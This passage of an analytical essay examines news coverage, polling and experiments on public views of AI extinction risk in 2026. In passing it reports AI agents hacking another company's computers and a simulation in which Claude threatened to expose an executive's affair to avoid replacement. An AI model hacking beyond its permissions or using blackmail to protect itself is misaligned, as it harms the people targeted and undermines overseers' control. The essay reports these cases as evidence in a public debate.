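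The biggest gap in these studies is how readers reacted. Readers may have skipped the 7% of articles that mention existential risk, or those articles may have frightened them more than the 50% about jobs and elections. Finding out requires questioning readers as well as counting articles, as McCombs and Shaw did. Research of this kind seems fairly rare. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used surveys, and only 3.2%, about eight studies, analysed news.

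### Why the coverage is often thin

Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, mainly blames speed. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, she describes a system that rewards novelty. Companies keep releasing models and features, each release produces a burst of stories, and a story that is even a day late loses much of its value. She sees a lack of follow-up on whether the product worked, whether people adopted it and what the drawbacks were. By the time anyone could answer those questions, reporters have usually moved on to the next release.

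This routine gives companies considerable control over what reporters write about and when. Felix Simon, who studies news and AI at Oxford, told Straight Arrow that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, and that they focus on big releases while underestimating the effects AI already has. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic also blames social media, because journalists see the same posts and converge on the same story. But he defends reporters who pursue executives' predictions of mass unemployment, since asking about them is part of the job. Freethink points out that threatening news also attracts readers. These are the views of experienced people rather than measurements, although the British figures from 2018 fit what Porto and Simon say about announcements.

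Few journalists specialise in AI, and a story about extinction may also require some knowledge of virology and nuclear command. On 9 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god," according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. A specialist might have asked Hinton how he arrived at that figure.

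Even specialist reporters find expert disagreement difficult to cover. False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one, as when a broadcaster has a lone climate sceptic debate a climate scientist. Reporters can avoid it on climate change because they know what nearly all the scientists think. But eminent researchers disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI, and giving each side equal time may be fair to them without teaching the audience anything.

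In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) breaks a forecast of extinction by 2030 into several separate claims. AI would have to acquire dangerous capabilities, people would have to deploy it, safeguards would have to fail, and the result would have to be extinction rather than a lesser harm such as a severe cyberattack. Each claim needs its own argument. He also wants reporters to keep the word "could" when a source uses it, and forecasters to explain what evidence would change their minds. Readers could then see which claims experts disagree about.

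### The argument over September 2026

By all accounts, the press covered extinction risk heavily in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and calls from AI executives for a slowdown. Critics on the left and the right accused the press of spreading panic, but for nearly opposite reasons. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, says that reporters repeated doomsday claims without evidence. In his view, this helped companies exaggerate what their software can do and distracted the public from corporate power and political corruption. The conservative media monitor Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, suspects the media of campaigning for rules that would favour the biggest AI companies. The conservative outlet Townhall, in *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026), complained that TIME had not disclosed two reporters'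 ties to a donor-funded fellowship.

Some of the examples are hard to defend. Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) quotes the NBC presenter Savannah Guthrie opening the Today programme on 14 September with "Doomsday warning!" The next evening, David Muir of ABC told viewers that a former AI researcher had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Muir seems to have confused two people. Coxon was the former researcher, but the estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. Viewers trying to judge the motives behind the estimate would therefore have considered the wrong person.

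The best reply to the charge of panic is that the events were newsworthy. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers that summer, and people who build such systems were saying publicly that they feared for humanity. A newspaper can accurately report these fears without knowing whether they are justified. Bode's "zero evidence" is fair if it refers to a deadline for extinction, but the hacks were evidence that developers can lose control of their agents. He also accuses the press of telling people that software had gained human-level awareness, but the most quoted lines of Coxon's warning, which are about superintelligence and recklessness, don't mention awareness.

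The idea that the warnings were disguised advertising is even weaker, though it has some merit. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings would be terrible marketing because they threatened the companies with halts to data centre construction and damage to their planned share sales. But a warning that hurts a company with investors can still help it in other ways. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, thinks that talk of doomsday helps the companies recruit a certain kind of employee.

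Other critics were less worried that coverage frightened readers than that it left them uninformed. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that it gave readers few answers. Prospect found that journalists did remarkably little to question where the claims came from, since they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that reporters believe industry insiders too readily and put their critics in a "sceptics box". The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, went further and argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Jeff Jarvis, a critic of the news media, said that the real story is the ideology and power of the executives whom journalists treat as sages. Downes (2026), in *They’re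 Covering the Wrong AI Story*, summarised his argument and mostly endorsed it.

In the press's defence, reporters can't settle a question that divides the experts, and insiders do see things that outsiders can't. Ball's rule would have journalists discount the people most likely to know that a safety test had failed. But better coverage was possible, and Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* provided it the same month. It described the main routes to extinction and compared some of them with RAND's 2025 research. For example, it reported RAND's conclusion that safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch, and that this could change if militaries put AI into the decision chain. It also quoted Coxon admitting that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. An explainer like this gives readers something to check, even though it doesn't tell them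 whom to believe. I think the complaint about ignorance is therefore the stronger of the two, because journalists could have addressed it without ignoring the news.

Commentators can be hard to sort into camps. Science and Culture quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, telling the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that AI will not kill all humans by 2030. But Marcus also called Coxon's account of the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", while disagreeing about the timing, as Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, criticizes the press for the opposite of alarmism, saying that a depressingly large share of AI coverage in leading American outlets plays the technology down.

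All of this is commentary, and examples chosen by critics can't show what coverage was typical. The L.A. Times wrote that almost no news site or cable show had resisted the doomsday story. But in *Fox News: Who Cares if AI Kills Us All!*, Decoding Fox News (2026) concluded from 20 hours of viewing in the week to 20 September that the network was defending the AI industry, and Bonilla thought CBS had let viewers decide for themselves.

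*Six Couches, One Letter, and a $5,000 Check* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of nine outlets' coverage over one weekend, is the closest thing to a measurement. It found that the outlets differed in tone and emphasis, but no two contradicted each other on the facts. This is weak evidence because it covers only one weekend, and outlets can agree on the facts while all leaving out the same context.

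A proper count would use a random sample of all news from August to October 2026, including broadcasts and paywalled articles. Coders would record how many stories mentioned extinction, whom each story quoted, and whether stories that gave a probability also gave its source. The number of stories mentioning extinction would help test the charge of panic, and the other two measures would test whether audiences got what they needed to judge the claims.

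## What opinion polls show and what they cannot

In September and October 2026, after well-publicised warnings from AI researchers and executives, at least seven polls measured Americans' views on AI. Most respondents were worried, and most wanted development to slow down. But the percentages varied so much with the wording that a campaigner and an industry lobbyist could each cite an honest poll on nearly the same proposal and give very different impressions of public opinion.

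### How many people expect extinction

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

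Ten days later the figure seemed to have risen to 73%, the share of adults in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) who said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. In October the figure seemed to have fallen to 33%, the share who said in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that there was a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

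These polls could differ even if opinion did not change between them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be somewhat concerned about it, call it a moderate risk and deny that it is high. In the Politico poll, 37% chose "almost certain" or "significant", which is close to the ABC figure. A headline saying that most Americans think AI could wipe out humanity is therefore accurate, but only because "could" covers even small chances.

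People also worry more about other dangers. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found more worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

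Party differences also depend on the level of risk being measured. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters thought destruction almost certain. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Pollsters offered people different choices about the pace of AI development, so the results are hard to compare without seeing those choices. Three more polls belong in the comparison. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, as reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September, and Mousicos (2026) described the results just before the midterm elections in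 *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The Los Angeles Times reported the third poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, on 8 October in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce risks; or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
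| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac | Stop until safety can be evaluated; slow down; or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC | The pace is too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

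The 48% in the first row and the 30% in the third are answers to similar proposals, since stopping until someone can evaluate safety is a kind of pause. The main difference is probably that Public First didn't offer slower development as an answer, so people who wanted it had to choose a pause, choose to continue, or say "don't know". Quinnipiac did offer it, and it was the most popular of the four answers. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, which is a stronger demand than either proposal.

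Support for a pause looks higher still when people judge it on its own. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had called for a pause in 2023, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. In the same survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so many people must have supported both, and their support for a pause doesn't show that they prefer it to the alternatives.

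Bryson Gillette asked specifically about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. A person could oppose that and still want better chatbots next year, so the 58% does not measure support for pausing AI in general.

Questions about competition show the same problem. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important for the US to stay ahead. Yet most people in the CBS survey thought the US must develop AI faster than China. Many Americans evidently want both, and pollsters have to make them choose to find out which one they would give up. Even that choice is easy when the question mentions no downside. Quinnipiac's question did mention that independent safety standards might slow development, and 86% still supported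 requiring companies to meet them.

Pollsters can check how much wording matters by asking about one policy in several ways. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested eight versions of a question about federal oversight on a sample of likely voters, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. This 19-point range is far wider than the margin of error of any poll in the table. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so it had a reason to choose favourable wordings, but it published the lowest figure as well as the highest.

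### Trust in the companies

Polls that asked about trust in different ways gave more consistent results. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

Despite public distrust of executives, about half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing, a view that was common among press critics that month.

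People who distrust the companies may not trust politicians much either. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few respondents thought either major party had an advantage on the issue.

### Can one poll show a three-point rise?

Reuters/Ipsos also asked about AI's effect on society. In September, 39% called it negative, up from 36% in August and, according to the news report, the highest share since the question was first asked in March. September's warnings may have made people more negative.

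A poll's margin of error describes how far its result may differ from the whole population's answer because it reached one random sample instead of another. A change between two polls has a larger margin than either poll alone, because luck affects both samples. For two independent random samples, the usual 95% margin is:

margin of the change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p is the share giving the answer and n is the number of people in the sample. September's sample was 1,277. The August figure presumably comes from the political survey that Ipsos (2026) ran for Reuters from 21 to 24 August, with 1,215 people. So:

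1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61/1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1,215) = 0.038

The change was 3 points, with a margin of 3.8 points either way, so opinion could have become almost 7 points more negative or slightly less negative. If nobody had changed their mind, two samples of this size would still differ by at least 3 points about one time in eight. The real margin is slightly larger because the answers were weighted to match the population. Combining the pollster's published margins gives about 4.2 points. The rise may be real, but we can't distinguish it from noise with these two polls. Each would have needed about 2,000 respondents for a 3-point change to meet the usual standard of statistical significance.

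The margin also leaves out any effect of the question itself, which can be much bigger. The October poll for ABC and the Washington Post, which Ipsos also conducted, found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. In September the negative share was 39% and the positive share 11%, but about half of the respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Almost everybody picked a side in October, so the 18-point rise in the negative share doesn't by itself show that hostility grew. The positive share rose even more, by 31 points. If opinion was stable between the two polls, people who had been undecided leaned towards "good" when they had to choose.

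In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years. 16% expected a positive impact, 40% expected a negative one, 31% chose a middle option of equal amounts of both, and 13% were not sure. AI's critics are therefore a clear majority in some polls and a large minority in others.

### When concern rose

The best evidence of change in public opinion comes from polls that ask the same question for years. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

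| Date | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came in less than eight months, between December 2022 and early August 2023. A 14-point change is far too large to be sampling noise, since even with samples of 1,000 the margin of error for the change would be between 4 and 5 points. During those months ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022, reached a mass audience, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, and the Center for AI Safety issued its statement on extinction. Pew's figures can't show how much of the increase was due to each of these events.

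Other repeated questions suggest a second rise, between 2025 and early 2026. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and by March 2026 that had reached 55%. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a similar trend in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, where the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Gallup (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in the same polling. Pew's question didn't show this second rise, perhaps because people with mixed feelings could keep giving that answer even as they grew more pessimistic about AI's effects.

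Quinnipiac repeated its question after the September warnings and got 53%, two points below March. Along with the ambiguous change in the Reuters/Ipsos series, this gives little support to the idea that the warnings turned people against AI in general. Comparisons across pollsters are weaker evidence, but they point the same way. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% held that view in an Economist/YouGov poll, more than the 64% AP-NORC found in October. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters already preferred careful development to a race with countries like China. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

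The warnings may have changed narrower beliefs, such as whether developers can control their own agents. Nobody can tell from these polls, because the pollsters had no earlier answers to the same questions. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of mostly American and European surveys, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) had already identified the shortage of high-quality tracking studies as a major gap.

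### Worry without priority

Polls are least encouraging for campaigners on salience, or how important people consider AI relative to other issues. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. This finding is fairly credible because the foundation would presumably have preferred a different result.

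A year later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters, and more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

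"Don't care" may be too harsh a description of these voters. Some may have called extinction likely without much thought, as people often do when asked about an unfamiliar subject. Others may believe it but see no way to prevent it by voting. A Minnesota truck driver told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job, and said of AI in general that he couldn't do anything to control it.

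The list of possible answers can also hide an issue. When Ipsos asked in August 2026 for the most important problem facing the country, 22% chose the economy, unemployment and jobs, 13% chose threats to democracy and 11% chose corruption. The published categories didn't include AI. At most the 7% recorded as "other" can have named it, but a driver worried about losing work to AI could reasonably have chosen the jobs category. Concern about AI may therefore affect votes even when polls record it as concern about something else. Data centres are a likely example, since about two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building new ones, and the subject featured in major midterm races.

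No exit poll from the November midterms seems to have measured how much AI mattered to voters. Mousicos wrote beforehand that fears about AI could sway the elections, but Bryson Gillette's survey asked about superintelligence, not about what would decide people's votes. The issue seems unlikely to have moved many votes, because so few people thought either party was better at handling it.

To test the agenda-setting prediction, pollsters would have to ask people what the most important problem is, with AI as a possible answer, before September and for some months afterwards. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, but people are much more likely to notice a story than to rank its subject above the price of food.

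### Experts, elites and other countries

It would help to know whether the public is more worried about AI than experts are, but "expert" is hard to define. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public mostly feared AI getting out of control and saw few benefits, while the people on the list saw many benefits and talked more about regulation. Among those on the list, academics, younger people and those who were not billionaires came closest to the public's views.

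The comparison is uneven, because members of the public entered their hopes and fears on a website built for the study, while the researchers took the influential figures' views from magazine interviews. Time's list also includes artists and company founders, so it represents prominent people rather than experts on risk. The researchers suggest that talk of regulation served to deflect attention from making money, but published interviews can't show whether that was the motive. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but can be more worried about particular risks and uses.

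Public First put its Politico questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the US, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Ukrainian outlet IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 45% to 51% of people in each country supported a pause, and 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. On average, 12% thought this was almost certain, compared with 17% in the US. But all six are rich Western countries, and Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more positive about AI.

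The best evidence on what kind of regulation people want comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the US. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the researchers varied these features independently, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices, which a simple question about "regulation" can't do.

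Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals that put it first roughly 56% of the time, against 44% for those favouring innovation, a 12-point gap. Their preferences for government control and for international rules were only about a quarter as strong. They preferred safety whether the proposal concerned the workplace, policing or war, and left-right ideology made no difference to their choices.

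The averages conceal real disagreements between countries:

- The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the US and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance.
- People in China, Germany, Britain and the US preferred government control. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.
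- Five countries favoured international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

The last result should discourage campaigners for an AI treaty, since such a treaty would most need the agreement of the US and China. The study also found that, within countries, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less than everyone else about putting safety first and more about having governments in charge. Officials and senior journalists mostly belong to that group, so they may underestimate how cautious the public is.

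Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy is badly out of line with what citizens want, which is a fair reading of the choices their respondents made. But the respondents judged proposals with no stated costs, and the researchers didn't ask whether anyone would change their vote to get the policy they preferred.

### Why September's polls can't assign credit

Polls can show that 73% of Americans are worried about human survival, but not whether campaign groups or newspaper coverage contributed to that worry. Within a few months, people heard about the agent hacks, an Anthropic researcher's resignation, the executives' call for a slowdown and Trump's dismissal of the danger, while many were also using AI at work. A poll records the combined effect of all this and of what people already believed.

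Comparing the 69% who had followed the slowdown news with those who hadn't would not show whether the coverage made people more worried. People who follow such news probably differ from others in age, education and politics, and some follow it because they were already worried. Even if worry clearly rose among them, the rise would be due partly to the press and partly to the people whose words it reported.

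Questioning the same people before and after an event would show whether anyone had changed their mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes fairly close. It reports answers to the same core questions from 1,330 members of the public in February and March and from 1,320 in June and July. A further wave could show whether answers changed after September, but not which of that month's events had changed them.

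## Randomised experiments on risk messages

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, which polls can't test. In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who sees a message. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

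### The distraction claim

In June 2023 an editorial in Nature argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now". Price noted in his reply that the editorial also called such talk "fearmongering". That year in Scientific American, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly accused company labs of publishing pseudoscientific reports that draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

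The claim returned in September 2026, after OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and SpaceX's Elon Musk called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that it hardly matters whether the executives believe their warnings, because either way the warnings give them an excuse to ignore the damage AI already does. Lennard also found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing in both parties. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers that summer, which could equally explain the timing.

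Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People and institutions can pay attention to only so much at once.
2. Extinction warnings take up some of that attention.
3. At least part of it would otherwise have gone to immediate harms.
4. With less attention, immediate harms get less regulation and do more damage.

The third step is the most doubtful, because the attention could have come from news about football or a trade dispute instead. Someone who clicks on a story about extinction might also go on to read about biased hiring software.

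### Five headlines and 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the third step on ordinary readers. They ran three experiments in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

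The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

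Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording combined several questions. In the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study included all three ratings.

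The researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. Preregistration stops researchers from inventing a hypothesis to fit a chance result, but a test can still be significant by chance. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If no headline had any effect, about three of the 69 tests would still be significant (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The adjusted p-values correct for this.

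The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Difference | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
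| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is modest, at 7% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. The average doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because the same rise could come from 28 people in every 100 answering one point higher than they otherwise would have, from 14 answering two points higher, or from many people moving up while a smaller number moved down.

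Readers of extinction headlines rated immediate harms higher in six of the seven comparisons, although only the difference in Study 1 remained statistically significant after the correction. If the headlines had distracted readers from these harms, the ratings should have fallen. Reading about extinction may have made people slightly readier to believe that AI can cause immediate harms too.

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just short of significance, and someone defending the distraction claim could fairly cite the result. The same question in Study 3 produced a small rise. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in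 Study 2.

Study 3 is the better evidence because it was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But it had no British participants, and the two results differ by more than chance usually produces. It is therefore possible that the headlines distracted some British readers and that nobody has checked since. More likely, the difference is one of the few odd results that dozens of tests will produce.

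People in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they saw. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about the same. People who take extinction literally should rate its impact higher than that of job losses, so many participants may not have pictured it in any detail.

### Newsrooms and legislatures

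Nature's editorial was about regulation, and an experiment on readers provides little evidence about regulators. Readers can rate their concern about both extinction and biased software ten out of ten, because a rating scale doesn't limit total concern. But an editor with one free reporter has to choose one story, and a committee with one free afternoon has to choose one subject for its hearing.

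Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so their experiment couldn't detect distraction that occurs when a newspaper covers one story instead of another. For example, a newspaper's only AI reporter might spend September on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and drop an investigation into a lender's software that rejects mortgage applicants. Readers may stay just as worried about bias in general, as the participants did, and never hear about this lender. The control group also read nothing, whereas distraction in a newspaper means that people read one story in place of another.

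Events after the warnings of spring 2023 provide a rough test of whether talk of hypothetical harms draws attention away from present ones. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had complained that such talk diverts money and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights that year, and Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose.

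Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better, because three of its four roundtables on risk related to existential risk. The organisers replied that other international and national bodies were already dealing with bias and job losses.

None of this shows what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed one of those bills. To test this, researchers would have to send different briefings to randomly chosen editors or legislative staff and then count the stories or hearings that followed. For now, extinction warnings do not seem to make readers care less about immediate harms, but we don't yet know whether they divert institutions from those harms.

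### Eight pages of warnings

In 2023 DAIR complained, among other things, that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from the people who build AI to the machine. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like wording has effects of this kind. The researchers collected 900 responses from US residents on Prolific between January and May 2026, and kept the 815 from people who had answered at least seven of nine reading questions correctly.

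Most participants read a packet of seven or eight pages about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). Each packet came in a human-like version and a plain version. For example, one article stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", which the plain version changed to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much each group's answers had changed.

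Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can support the hypothesis that a message has no effect as well as count against it. They treated anything below 3 as inconclusive. With both technologies combined, 12 of 13 measures favoured no difference between the wordings, and the measure of whether AI will match human teachers was inconclusive. For the share of blame people put on the AI system itself, the data were about seven times more probable if the wording made no difference than if it did.

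Reading one text that describes AI in human-like terms doesn't seem to shift blame onto the machine, although years of such reading might. Wording can affect other attitudes. In a German experiment with 862 people, participants trusted AI more when a news-style article described it in machine-like terms.

Another 97 of the 815 participants read a packet of warnings. It combined extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. The researchers included this packet to check that reading in one sitting could change views at all, and it did change them on two measures.

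| Average on a five-point scale | Before warnings | After warnings | Change | Change in the other four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is better) | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that humans could lose control | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The Bayes factor was 147,324 for the first row and about 37 for the second. These figures measure how strong the evidence is that views changed, not how much they changed. A drop of 0.40 is equivalent to 40 in every 100 people moving down one step while the other 60 stay where they were, which is a lot for half an hour's reading.

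Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers, which is a weakness because people who read eight pages of warnings and then see the same question again can guess what the researchers expect. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, which could explain part of that drop.

The other four groups can serve as a makeshift control, because the packets were assigned at random and the questions changed in the same way for everyone. These groups' views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing became slightly more favourable. Relative to these groups, the warnings lowered both averages by about half a point, so the effect is probably real and somewhat larger than the published figures.

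The comparison also changes the third row, on worry about losing control. Hou and colleagues found no clear shift in this worry. However, the second survey's statements were more extreme, such as that people may become unable to turn advanced AI off, and agreement fell in every group. It fell least among those who had read the warnings, so the packet may well have increased this worry too. The reading tests removed far more people from some groups than others, so all these comparisons are approximate.

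The warnings about catastrophe didn't change how much people blamed users or developers, or their expectations about AI replacing human workers. The lack of change in expectations about jobs is slight further evidence against the distraction claim.

### One article or one sentence

Hou and colleagues expected warnings to work partly because of a May 2024 experiment published in Science Communication in 2025. Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks, while a control group read only a definition of AI. Both articles covered everyday subjects such as health care, jobs, policing and schools.

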